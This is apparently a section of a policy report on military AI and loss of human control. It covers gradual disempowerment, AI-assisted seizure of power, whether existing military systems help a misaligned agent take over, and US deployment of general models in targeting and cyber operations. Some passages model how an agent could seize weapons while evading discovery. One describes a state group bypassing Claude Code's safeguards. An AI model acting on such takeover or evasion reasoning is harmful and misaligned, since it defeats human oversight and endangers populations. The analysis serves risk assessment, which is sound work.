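Delegating work and fighting to AI could eventually leave governments with less need to listen to their citizens. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that states serve their citizens partly because they depend on them for work, taxes and military service. The need for educated workers and motivated soldiers gave governments a reason to pay for schools and extend political rights. States funded mainly by oil depend less on taxpayers and can more easily ignore them. If AI did most of the work and the fighting, other states could become similarly independent of their citizens, even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

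A government that harms the population its soldiers come from risks its soldiers staging a coup or standing aside while others overthrow it. Soldiers can also refuse particular orders. Military automation weakens both restraints, and AI surveillance might let a state break up protests before they grow. Kulveit and colleagues expect military competition to push states towards automation, because a country that relies on people for its defence could fall behind one that does not.

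The restraint could fail long before machines replace every soldier. Suppose a government orders its forces to fire on protesters, and the order succeeds only if a share k of all units obey. Let m be the share of units that are automated and always obey, and q the share of human units that refuse. The share that obeys is:

1 − q(1 − m)

If an order needs 70 per cent of all units and half of the human units refuse, an entirely human force stops it, because only 50 per cent obey. If 40 per cent of the units are automated, they all obey, and so do half of the human units, which make up another 30 per cent of the force. That makes 70 per cent, so the government can carry out the order even though its soldiers are as willing to refuse as before. More generally, the order succeeds once m, the automated share of the force, reaches 1 − (1 − k)/q, where k is the share of all units the order needs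 and q is the share of human units that refuse.

Narrow systems could be enough for people to lose control. A drone that patrols a street and fires at whatever its recognition software flags does not need to plan. The argument's weak assumption is that automated units always obey, because technicians still have to arm, repair and launch them, and could refuse. But there would be fewer technicians than there were soldiers, and a government could more easily choose them for their loyalty.

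The rest of the argument requires much more capable AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence mainly because machines outcompete them in almost every role, including office work, management and art. A state with an automated army but a human workforce would still need its workers and taxpayers. Narrow military AI could therefore remove one of the state's reasons to serve people, but not all of them. The scenario does not require AI systems to seek power, but many of them would probably be general agents. The argument therefore gives more support to the claim that people could lose control without a hostile agent than to the claim that they could lose it without any agent.

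Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may live comfortably but have little influence over the economy or the state. In absolute disempowerment, they may struggle to meet basic needs or lose basic freedoms. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could become effectively irreversible.

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse. Real societies also produce opposition, social conflict and changes of opinion, which could slow or reverse the process. Jedlička also argues from the history of weapons that inventing a technology and adopting it are separate choices, so military automation is not inevitable.

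This is a fair criticism of how smoothly the scenario unfolds, but Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance. They argue that if people tried to protect their jobs through the state, companies would use their growing wealth to push the state the other way. Timing probably matters more than either side's general view of history. Strikes work best while the government still needs the strikers, and protests while soldiers might refuse to break them up. Jedlička's objection is therefore strong for the early stages and weaker once a state has automated its security forces.

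### When people supply the planning

A small group could also deliberately use capable AI to take control from everyone else. Carlsmith looks for advanced capability, planning and strategic awareness in a single AI system, but people can already plan and have strategic awareness, so they may only need AI to supply the advanced capability.

Suppose an intelligence agency has a system that is better than any human at breaking into networks and persuading people, but cannot plan a campaign. Officers choose the targets, decide when to stay hidden and plan how to respond if they are discovered. The system carries out each step. If the agency used the system to seize enough infrastructure to exclude everyone else from power permanently, most of humanity would be as powerless as after an AI takeover. This could also happen sooner, because it would not require a system with strategic awareness.

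Under most classifications this would be misuse, because the operators choose the harm and can switch the system off whenever they like. Under Chin and colleagues' definition, the agency would have gained control that everyone else had lost.

This case arguably does involve an agent, since the officers and the system together have all three of Carlsmith's properties. But human planners have limits that an AI planner might not. Officers can direct only so many operations at once, whereas an AI planner could run as many copies as its computers allowed. The officers' messages and purchases also leave evidence for investigators, and some officers may leak the plan or refuse to continue. Laws and access controls already exist to deal with people, but preventing an AI system from forming dangerous plans requires new technical methods.

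Stuxnet is a precedent, on a much smaller scale, for dividing the work between human planners and software. It physically damaged uranium centrifuges at Iran's Natanz facility, and humans did all the strategic planning. Automated forces would make a larger plot easier because its leaders would need fewer people to cooperate.

### Whether the definition is too wide

If control means reliably achieving one's goals, every defeated army has lost control. Critics can reasonably say that such a broad definition obscures what is unusual about AI. A broken radio and an AI system that resists shutdown would both count as loss of control, although they require very different responses.

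Chin and colleagues accept that loss of control is common, and give missed trains and lost elections as examples. They reply that control always belongs to some party and comes in levels, so one has to ask who has lost control, and of what. Their example is the *Titanic*, which could have stayed afloat with four of its watertight compartments flooded, but the iceberg opened five. Even then, with enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation, the crew could have lost the ship and still saved the passengers. They care most about whether people can contain a failure and recover from it.

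This reply makes the definition more useful, but it also concedes part of the criticism, because the word "control" no longer separates a minor failure from a catastrophe. When one army jams another, control mostly passes from one group of people to another. The border war is worse in this respect, because both governments lose control. To judge how serious a case is, one has to know how many people have lost control and whether they could get it back:

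| Case | Who loses control | What could restore it | Would the loss last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming cuts off a headquarters | One army | A new radio link | Probably not, though a lost battle could have lasting effects |
| Officers approve targets in 20 seconds | Officers and their commanders | More reviewers or fewer targets | No, but the deaths are permanent |
| Analysts can no longer find targets themselves | One army | Retraining while some experts remain | Perhaps for years |
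| A faulty border monitor leads to war | Both governments | A ceasefire | Usually not, unless the war becomes nuclear |
| An influence system distorts a public's goals | The public | Corrections and independent news | Only if one group controls the information |
| A state no longer needs human soldiers | Its population | Strikes, or technicians who refuse to help | Quite possibly |
| A small group directs a very capable system | Everyone outside the group | Leaks, defections or outside intervention | Quite possibly, if the group has time to secure its position |

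The last two cases are the most likely to last because they remove the means of recovery. An army whose radios are jammed can still build better ones, but a government with automated forces could stop its citizens from voting it out or overthrowing it. That could make the loss of control very persistent, in the sense Stix and colleagues use, even though no AI system resisted correction. The loss might not be permanent, because the people who supply and repair the automated forces would keep some power over the government until machines could replace them too.

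## Whether military systems add to what a general agent could already do

An army's drones and jammers add little to the danger from a misaligned agent if the agent could get equally powerful means without them. People who make this substitution argument point out that a civilian robot can pick up a gun, and that an AI able to design and manufacture its own chips could also manufacture weapons. They think the danger begins when someone builds a system that can plan to take power and carry out the plan. In their view, starting on a commercial cloud service instead of a military server would delay such a system only slightly.

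One argument that military systems add to what a general agent could do is that an agent without them has to acquire weapons, and this extra work gives people more chances to notice. An agent that takes over a frigate, unlike one that takes over a cargo ship, has missiles and targeting radar immediately. Military systems might therefore let a weaker agent do great harm, and do it sooner.

Both sides could be right, about different agents. Suppose an agent needs ability t to take over existing military systems, and a higher ability b to build or acquire equivalents. Existing systems then decide whether a catastrophe is possible only for agents between the two levels. If ability doubles every d months, AI progress crosses this gap in:

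d × log₂(b/t) months

If b is eight times t, the gap lasts three years when ability doubles every year and one year when it doubles every four months. Nobody has measured either level, and ability is not really a single number. But the formula shows why the substitution argument should be more convincing to someone who expects very fast progress.

An agent above level b might still use existing systems to save time. Suppose people have a 10 per cent chance each month of discovering and stopping its preparations. The agent would have about an 8 per cent chance of finishing if it needed 24 months to build an arsenal in secret, but an 81 per cent chance if it needed two months to break into an existing one. Military networks are better guarded, but the monthly chance of discovery there would have to exceed 70 per cent before breaking in became the worse option.

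This comparison leaves out civilian systems that an agent could take over just as quickly, such as power grids and delivery drones. To make a difference, a military system has to offer something that they do not. It might do a task better than the agent can, or it might provide things that skill cannot directly replace, such as a transmitter near the front, secret recordings of enemy radars, live pictures of a battlefield or the authority to give orders.

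### Persuasion

General models can already persuade people. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, ordinary commercial models, including versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, were more persuasive than debate champions and canvassers. The models were instructed to argue by supplying information. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes and rated it again. The AI moved them 5.9 points further than the canvassers did and 4.6 points further than the debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the policies, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the first two studies, none of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

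In another experiment, the AI also drew larger donations than professional canvassers. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, while talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years raised it by about 7 pence.

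The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Any fluent general model can write this much this quickly, so an army's influence system would probably add little to a general agent's skill. The experiments included no purpose-built influence system for comparison, so this remains uncertain.

A general agent would find it harder to replace access to an audience. When the researchers contacted participants again after a median of ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A campaign would therefore have to reach the same people repeatedly, through accounts or services they already use, like the chatbot in the covert persuasion experiment. Companies own most of these channels, so an agent would gain more from controlling a popular app than from controlling an army's propaganda software.

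An existing military system can offer an agent the authority to give orders, which is hard to replace with persuasive skill. A soldier who receives a properly authenticated order does not need persuading. An agent without that authority would have to deceive an officer or steal the authentication codes, and a single suspicious officer could expose it.

### Control of machines

General models are quickly getting better at controlling robots. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), they controlled a simulated humanoid. Each model practised each of ten household and light industrial tasks five times, keeping only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

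OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. GPT-6.2 Astra made no mistakes when playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting parts onto a cart. But no model got any laundry into the washing machine, and the models got a dish into the dishwasher rack in only five of their 90 combined attempts.

Real robots are harder for language models to control. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from a company that ranks robot-control systems, reports that the best language model fully finished one in ten of the hardest tasks on a real-robot benchmark. Each completed task took about 30 minutes and cost $115 in model use. Those figures appear to include failed attempts, so a single attempt probably takes about three minutes, far too slow to steer a drone towards a moving vehicle. If progress since September 2026 continued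 for a year, the top model would finish about nine in ten of these tasks. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would finish about a quarter.

General AI models have outperformed specialised robot software at some tasks but not others. The Chinese news article *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, from Wallstreetcn, describes an October 2026 test in which four general models beat specialised systems at following instructions and understanding space. All four lost to one specialised system, Paimon, at complex movements such as opening doors and pouring. They also did worse when the camera image was noisy or partly blocked, which would matter in smoke or dust. By late November, newer language models held the top two places in Playground's overall ranking, ahead of every dedicated robot model.

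Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. This supports the reply to the substitution argument, because a ready-made narrow system supplied a skill the general model lacked. However, the controller does not have to be military, since consumer drones already have software that keeps them level and flies them to a chosen point.

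Existing military hardware would give an agent large numbers of weapons that already carry explosives and are close to possible targets. An agent could buy consumer drones, but it would then have to obtain explosives, attach them and move the drones into range. It would need human helpers or capable robots for these steps, and a model that cannot do simple physical tasks is still some way from doing this work itself.

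### Target recognition

Most public tests favour specialised models at finding targets, but many of them used general models that are now old. *FUSAR-KLIP* (2025) compared both kinds on images from imaging radar, which look quite unlike photographs. They had to answer questions about what an image contained:

| Model | Identified the target | Counted the targets | Located the target |
|---|---|---|---|
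| GPT-5 | 67% | 35% | 28% |
| Gemini 3 | 40% | 21% | 41% |
| Grok 4 | 29% | 19% | 54% |
| Qwen3-VL | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| FUSAR-KLIP (specialised) | 96% | 98% | 97% |

The gap is large, but the test conditions favoured the specialised model. Its developers had fine-tuned it on questions of the same type, made from similar images, while the general models had no such training. Some of the gap therefore reflects practice at this task.

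*Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (2025) tested whether models could find small vehicles in aerial images. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite found 26 per cent of the vehicles present, and only 6.6 per cent of the vehicles it reported were real. YOLOv8, a small specialised detector that the researchers had adapted to the region, found 76 per cent, and 70 per cent of those it reported were real. Flash-Lite was a small, cheap model even when Google released it, so these results are weak evidence about the best general models of late 2026.

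The review *Multimodal Large Language Models for Remote Sensing Image Understanding* (2026) found that specialised models were better at locating objects, while general models often did better on newer benchmarks. No public test compares the latest general models with a target recogniser that an army uses, and armies have good reason to keep secret how well their recognisers perform.

An agent may not need to recognise targets well itself. The review describes systems in which a language model plans the work and sends each image to a specialised detector. Such detectors are freely available, and *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and Eiring, 2026) examined whether they could do military work. It used public models and civilian data because public military datasets are scarce, and tested eight detectors on new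 images of military vehicles. The better these detectors become at such work, the less skill an agent gains from an army's own recogniser.

Access to military sensors would help a general agent mainly in attacking targets that move. For a fixed target such as a power station, an old satellite photograph is good enough. But if a missile launcher can drive at 30 kilometres an hour, an hour-old image leaves a circle of about 2,800 square kilometres to search, although roads and terrain would reduce that area. A live drone feed removes most of the uncertainty about where the launcher is.

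### Jamming

General models read radio signals poorly at first, but some extra training helps greatly. In *Seeing Radio*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026) converted signals into images and asked a general vision-language model to identify 57 kinds of modulation, the patterns by which a radio wave carries information. Light additional training raised the model's accuracy from about 10 to nearly 90 per cent without changing its design. In *RF-GPT*, Zou, Tian and colleagues (2026) found that their radio-trained model performed well on tasks where general models without such training "largely fail".

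A model trained on synthetic signals can interpret real ones. *RF-Analyzer* (2026) tested RF-GPT, which had learned from synthetic images of the radio spectrum, on live radio signals. It scored five out of five on most of them, but only two out of five in a crowded band. The general model without radio training missed several of the same signals entirely.

This weakens the case that an agent would need an army's recordings, but only for signals whose design is public. Nobody can accurately simulate a radar mode they know nothing about, and armed forces keep some modes out of use until a war starts so that rivals cannot record them. Even for ordinary signals, radio researchers have far less data than the text and image collections that general models learn from. To train a broad radio model, *Radio-FM* (2026) had to clean and standardise 15 separate datasets.

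After recognising a signal, a jammer must still choose what to transmit. No public test compares a general model with a specialised system at making that choice against a radar that reacts. *When Does Multimodal AI Help?* (2026) points out that even for recognising signals, earlier studies of vision-language models had not compared them with simpler specialised networks on equally difficult tasks.

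The nearest public work is defensive. *How to Combat Reactive and Dynamic Jamming Attacks with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained small learning systems to keep a radio link working by changing power, modulation or channel. These systems use the same kind of updated values as the jammer described at the start, and no general model is involved. In *Small Language Model enabled Autonomous agent for Language-Conditioned Cognitive Radar* (2026), a language model chooses a method for suppressing a jammer, then passes the directions of the target and the jammer to separate physics software for the calculation.

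A general agent might use the same division of labour to replace a specialised jammer. A large model that takes seconds to answer is too slow to follow a radar that changes frequency between pulses. But it could write a small, fast program in advance and improve it after each attempt, much as language models already control robots by writing code.

The program would still need a transmitter. A jammer ten kilometres from a radar needs about 100 times as much power as one a kilometre away to produce the same signal strength at the radar's receiver, because signal strength falls with the square of the distance. Armies have powerful transmitters on aircraft and vehicles near the places where they expect to fight. An agent could cause local disruption with commercial radio equipment, but it would probably need an army's transmitters to jam an air-defence network. The substitution argument is therefore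 weaker for jamming than for persuasion, although an agent could also try to disable a radar by breaking into its computers or cutting off its electricity.

### What an AI would need to cause extinction

Researchers at RAND approached the question from the other end in 2025, by asking what an AI would need in order to kill everyone. They began with the hypothesis that no scenario would show AI to be a conclusive extinction threat, and tested it on nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the climate. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, who led the study, lists four things the AI would need:

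- an objective to cause extinction
- control of the key physical systems involved, such as the means to launch nuclear weapons or chemical factories
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it

The team concluded that an AI lacking any of these would fail. It also judged that even detonating all of the world's 12,000 or more nuclear warheads would probably not kill everyone. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, so an AI would have to find and kill isolated survivors. Killing everyone through climate change would require a few hundred megatons of very powerful greenhouse gases, less than the mass of plastic people make in a year.

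The study only partly supports the substitution argument. Its list of requirements includes access, so intelligence alone would not be enough. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) also lists access to real-world systems among the things AI would have to get much better at. But chemical factories and laboratories are mostly civilian, and the study's list doesn't require a target recogniser or a jammer. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* reports that, according to the study, an AI would need either human help or generally capable robots to act in the physical world. Military robots could meet part of that need, but so could civilian ones.

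Military systems matter most on the nuclear route. The study considers automated decisions and false information, which are among the six routes to nuclear escalation described earlier, as well as an AI that gains unauthorised control through computer links because safeguards have weakened. A government that automated nuclear decisions would hand over the authority that an agent would find hardest to get for itself. A nuclear war that left survivors would not meet RAND's test, but it would far exceed the threshold of one million deaths that Maas and colleagues use for a global catastrophe.

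An AI could also take power without killing everyone. A comment under *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a LessWrong reply to the RAND study, argues that extinction would be easy once an AI controlled the population, because it could make some people kill others, even with simple weapons, and would have no reason to hurry. If so, RAND's list describes a task that an AI could leave until after it had won. The harder task would be to gain control and keep it while governments used their armed forces to try to take it back. In the product D × A × F, control of military systems could therefore raise F, the chance that people fail to stop the agent, as well as A, its access.

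### Results that would favour each side

Researchers could measure the contribution of military systems by giving the same agent the same task in a simulated country, with and without access to them. The difference in its success rate is:

U = success with access − success without access

Suppose one agent succeeds in 60 per cent of runs with access and 10 per cent without, so U is 50 points. If a more capable agent succeeds in 80 per cent with access and 70 per cent without, U falls to 10 points. This would favour the substitution argument, especially if the weaker agents were still far from being able to take over the military systems. If U stayed near 50 points as agents improved, the ready-made systems would be adding something that the agents' greater ability did not replace.

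More specific tests could show what that something is:

| Test | Favours the substitution argument | Favours the reply |
|---|---|---|
| A general agent and an army's recogniser search the same footage | The agent matches it, perhaps by training its own detector | The agent stays far behind, even with all the public data |
| An agent tries to jam an unfamiliar simulated radar | It learns quickly from the radar's reactions | It fails without secret recordings |
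| An agent has to find moving targets | Commercial images are recent enough | It succeeds only with live military feeds |
| An agent has to get armed units to act | It can deceive officers or hire helpers | It succeeds only with authority to give orders |
| An agent starts on either a civilian or a military network | It takes about as long to gain control of weapons from both | It needs much longer from the civilian network, and defenders usually catch it |

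The runs without access would have to let the agent break into other systems, buy equipment and recruit people. If the simulation blocked those options, the agent could not look for a substitute, and U would be large even if access made little real difference.

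## Whether militaries are connecting general agents to such systems

By late 2026 the US armed forces had given most of their staff access to general AI models, built one into their main targeting software and set agents to work on the Army's computer networks. Unlike the convoy agent, no model in the programmes described below directly commands drones or a jammer. The programmes differ mainly in how much access the model has. It may summarise information, recommend an action, or act without a person approving each step. A misaligned agent could do more harm at each successive level.

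### Two million users of a general service

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI service, originally offered Google's Gemini. It now also gives about 3 million military and civilian staff access to versions of ChatGPT and Grok (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*). ChatGPT was added for unclassified work after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*).

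GenAI.mil had 1.5 million users in June, when officials boasted of using it to write reports to Congress (Hale, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, 2026). By September, more than 2 million people were using it in a single week (Graham, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, 2026), about two thirds of those with access. Around half a million were "power users" (Harper, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, 2026).

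These numbers measure how widely the Pentagon has distributed general models, but not how much the models can do. A model that drafts a memo on an unclassified network cannot order a strike, although its memo may mislead someone who can. The number of agents that staff build for themselves would be more informative, but the Pentagon may not know it. In *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), a defence intelligence security official told Washington Technology that tracking every agent's performance was a major challenge and that governing all of them would be nearly impossible.

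Even a summary can influence a military decision. Army Cyber Command uses a tool called NimbusAI to digest security data. In the U.S. Army's *Speed as a weapon*, one of the command's officers explains that soldiers now assess threats the software has already identified, instead of searching the data for them. Their position is much like that of an officer who reviews a recogniser's list of targets and never sees the vehicles it left out.

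### A language model inside the Maven targeting system

The Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, is the US military's main software for choosing and striking targets. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the think tank CSIS, describes how it works. Image-recognition models search satellite and drone pictures and mark possible targets. A user selects one, compares the time, distance and fuel involved in reaching it with different aircraft or weapons, and orders the strike from the same screen. In 2024, US Central Command's version used 179 data sources.

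The detectors are narrow systems of the kind described at the start. Palantir added a layer that lets a general language model use their output. Staff can ask questions in ordinary language, and the model can look for patterns across thousands of detections. Staff can also set up assistants with their own information and tools. In an example Palantir published in March 2026, an agent received detections from drone sensors and recommended what to do next.

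A general model already reads the results of narrow military systems. The model in Maven was Anthropic's Claude, because Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks. The United States then used Maven in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026.

Accounts differ on how much Claude contributed. According to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), Claude helped connect Maven's other parts, many of which predate language models, but did not directly recommend targets. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* relays a Washington Post report that the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Both accounts could be true if "the system" means Maven as a whole. According to George Washington University's *Media Tip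 Sheet* (2026), issued in the first week of the war, the Pentagon had not clarified exactly how it was using Claude. Maven as a whole clearly recommends targets, but it is uncertain how much of that work the general model did.

The war made Maven more popular. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes a Pentagon official who put the number of users at about 50,000 in January and more than 100,000 by September. Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, reports that the Marine Corps then expanded its access from 1 October.

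Two other projects would bring general models closer to the decision. In June 2026, the Pentagon announced Agent Network, whose agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and offer commanders targeting options "within seconds". The Pentagon said the agents would not select or strike targets themselves. The other project, COA-GPT, proposes courses of action for a battle and is meant to cut planning from hours or days to seconds, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*. The Army included COA-GPT in a large exercise in California in July 2026, but it remains experimental.

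### Whether people can check targets at this speed

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. These totals are consistent with a person having checked every target. At 30 minutes each, the time assumed in the earlier example, checking 340 targets a day would take about 21 officers working eight-hour shifts, and checking the first day's 1,000 would take about 63. A large military can find that many people, and it can check fixed targets months before a war begins.

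Claims about speed are more worrying. CSIS cites an anonymous official who said that image recognition had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had made it another five times faster. If the two gains multiply, work that took ten hours would take 12 minutes. All the human judgement would have to fit into those 12 minutes, unless more people shared the work. But the official may have been describing only one stage of the process, and nobody has published the measurements.

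A US missile strike on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on the first day of the war shows how checking can fail. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) puts the death toll at more than 170, mostly students. Defense One reports that the building had once belonged to the military base next door. It was fenced off between 2013 and 2016, but the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change, and the school became a target.

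Defense One concludes that Maven let officers choose targets faster than they could verify them. That is plausible, but more time would have helped only if the officers had used it to check a source other than the outdated database. As this report uses the term, the strike was an accident. The published findings attribute the mistake to old data and don't show that Claude or any other general model caused it.

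The strike was part of the background to a hearing that the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held in Washington on 16 September. The commission's notice for *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) listed witnesses from groups including Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, but nobody speaking for the armed forces. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that the witnesses told Congress human approval might not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. Without speakers for the armed forces, the hearing was better suited to explaining this danger than to establishing how often officers approve targets without a real check.

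### Agents that act inside computer networks

Military use of general agents is most advanced in cyber operations, where an agent needs no vehicle or weapon to act. In April 2026, Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington to build agents for jobs its human operators do. DefenseScoop reported that by August, 17 teams of agents were searching the Pentagon's networks every day, and some agents had played the attacker in tests.

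*ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) describes how US Army Cyber Command gives AI agents access to the Army's network. The agents first train in a sandbox, a closed copy of a network where mistakes do no damage. People then supervise them on the real network, check each piece of work and retrain them before the next one. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said in October that none of the agents had "strayed" and that the command wanted to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time".

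This is a sensible way to introduce a new system, but it depends on early behaviour predicting later behaviour. A fault that appears only in rare conditions, or once an agent has wider access, might not show up while people are checking every step. Checking also slows the agents down. TechRadar's *The US Army is training AI agents to work alongside human forces* quotes another general as saying that the Army defends its network at human speed while its adversaries work at machine speed. Eubank told reporters that the command had to decide how much risk to accept from agents, a decision that Breaking Defense suggested might lead to autonomous action in some emergencies.

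The Army is also planning agents for attack. In *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, Biddle (2026) described documents The Intercept obtained about a programme called ECHOTRIBBLE. Its agents would move through computer networks on their own, "identifying and neutralizing" targets. According to an answer to contractors' questions, the programme was mainly for offensive missions, and neutralising a target could mean disabling it temporarily or completely.

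Public records confirm much of this. Stanciuc (2026), in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*, found a requirement that the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight", including on air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection. In an example from the Army's slides, the software starts on a laptop, searches the local network and produces versions of itself for an iPad, a desktop Mac and a Windows machine. The Army therefore wants software that can copy itself, an ability that Dubber and Lazar thought would make a cyber agent so hard to stop.

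An air gap would make the agent harder to supervise, because its operators could not send it an order to stop. They would have to build in a time limit or get someone to the machines. The air gap would also limit the agent's capability, because the agent could not consult a large model in a distant data centre. It would have to carry a smaller one or find powerful computers on the enemy's network. The published details do not show whether a general model would do the planning. If not, ECHOTRIBBLE would be closer to the planner confined to networks, the example used earlier to test the separation argument.

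The programme was still only a plan in October. The Army chose one bid on 8 October, after receiving 65 initial papers from companies, but had not yet awarded the contract. Slides from June gave about 23 November as the date for a prototype, roughly six months after the start of work. If the six months run from the contract, the prototype would be due in April 2027 at the earliest.

Other officials have described stricter limits. In April, US Cyber Command, which directs cyber operations for all the services, was testing different levels of human oversight but had ruled out fully autonomous deployment, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). One official at the command said existing military rules already protected hospitals and schools, and that the command would test whether a model followed them. ECHOTRIBBLE may not strictly contradict this,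 because "minimal" oversight is still some oversight. But a person who approves the mission and then loses contact with the agent does not approve its individual steps.

| System | What the model does | Status in late 2026 | What people approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI.mil | Drafts and summarises | In service | How they use the text |
| Claude in Maven | Answers questions about targeting data and connects other software | Used in the war with Iran; the Pentagon has ordered its removal | Each target and strike |
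| COA-GPT | Proposes battle plans | Tested in July | The plan |
| Agent Network | Offers targeting options | Announced in June | Each target and strike |
| Task Force Lexington | Searches the Army's networks | In service, with access widening | Each piece of work, for now |
| ECHOTRIBBLE | Finds and disables enemy computers | Planned | Possibly only the mission |

This table relies heavily on what officials and contractors chose to publish. They have reasons to exaggerate what AI does for them, and Palantir's demonstrations are also advertising. Secrecy can also make the table understate the connections, because the most sensitive ones are the least likely to be made public. It also hides the details that matter most for loss of control, such as which commands an agent can issue without approval, how often people reject its suggestions, and whether anyone can withdraw its access during an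 operation. A change in permissions can allow a programme that only made recommendations to act on them, and outsiders might not notice.

### What is known about other countries

The clearest case outside the United States involves China. In November 2025, Anthropic concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had bypassed the safeguards of Claude Code, its programming agent, to carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic estimated that the agent had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* treats the case as a sign that governments now see agents as instruments of attack. The group's state sponsorship does not establish that the Chinese armed forces were responsible. But the case does show that a state can give a general agent hacking tools without a military contract or the developer's consent, so a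 company's contract terms are only a partial safeguard.

In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues at the US Army's Cyber Institute argue that agents are changing cyber operations faster than armed forces can develop the means to control them. They date the first documented autonomous cyberattack to September 2025.

Israel's best-known system, Lavender, is narrow. It marked people in Gaza as suspected militants, and according to Responsible Statecraft, Israeli forces largely ignored its false-positive rate of 10 per cent. This is evidence of hasty approval, but it does not show that Israel uses general agents. The Ukrainian drones that coordinate their own strikes do not need a language model either. CSIS notes that NATO allies also use Maven, but this does not show that Britain or any other ally has connected a general model to it. Most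 public evidence of such connections concerns the United States, which may reflect American openness and journalism as much as an American lead.

### Rules that limit access

The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack, and senior officials can, after a review, authorise a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself. Defense One describes a stricter policy, under which people must select all targets, but this may be true only of Maven and not of every weapon.

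The 2023 directive, the Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, also excludes autonomous cyber capabilities, so it would not cover ECHOTRIBBLE. The Pentagon's agents have the most freedom to act in cyber operations, though the laws of war and the rules for a particular operation would still apply.

Commitments on nuclear weapons are firmer but narrow. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use them. The second statement included China but did not mention the information leaders would rely on. Using a general model to summarise warnings of an attack could comply with that statement even if the summary misled a president. Neither statement provides for inspections.

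AI companies have also tried to limit access through their contracts. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what followed, based on the court's opinion. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. Anthropic refused such a term on 26 February, two days before the war with Iran began. On 3 March, Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days, by early September.

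The Pentagon argued that the limits were unnecessary because its own policies and the law already covered them, as Canadian Lawyer reported in *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. That is a reasonable point about the current rules. But the real disagreement was about who could later widen Claude's access, because the Pentagon can change its policies without asking anyone outside the government, while changing a contract would require Anthropic's agreement.

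The courts reached different results because the Pentagon relied on two separate laws. A federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful in August. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two to one, and Anthropic said it was considering further review, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Sources told the Washington Post in March that the Pentagon would not phase Claude out until it had found a replacement, so Maven may have kept using Claude past the original deadline.

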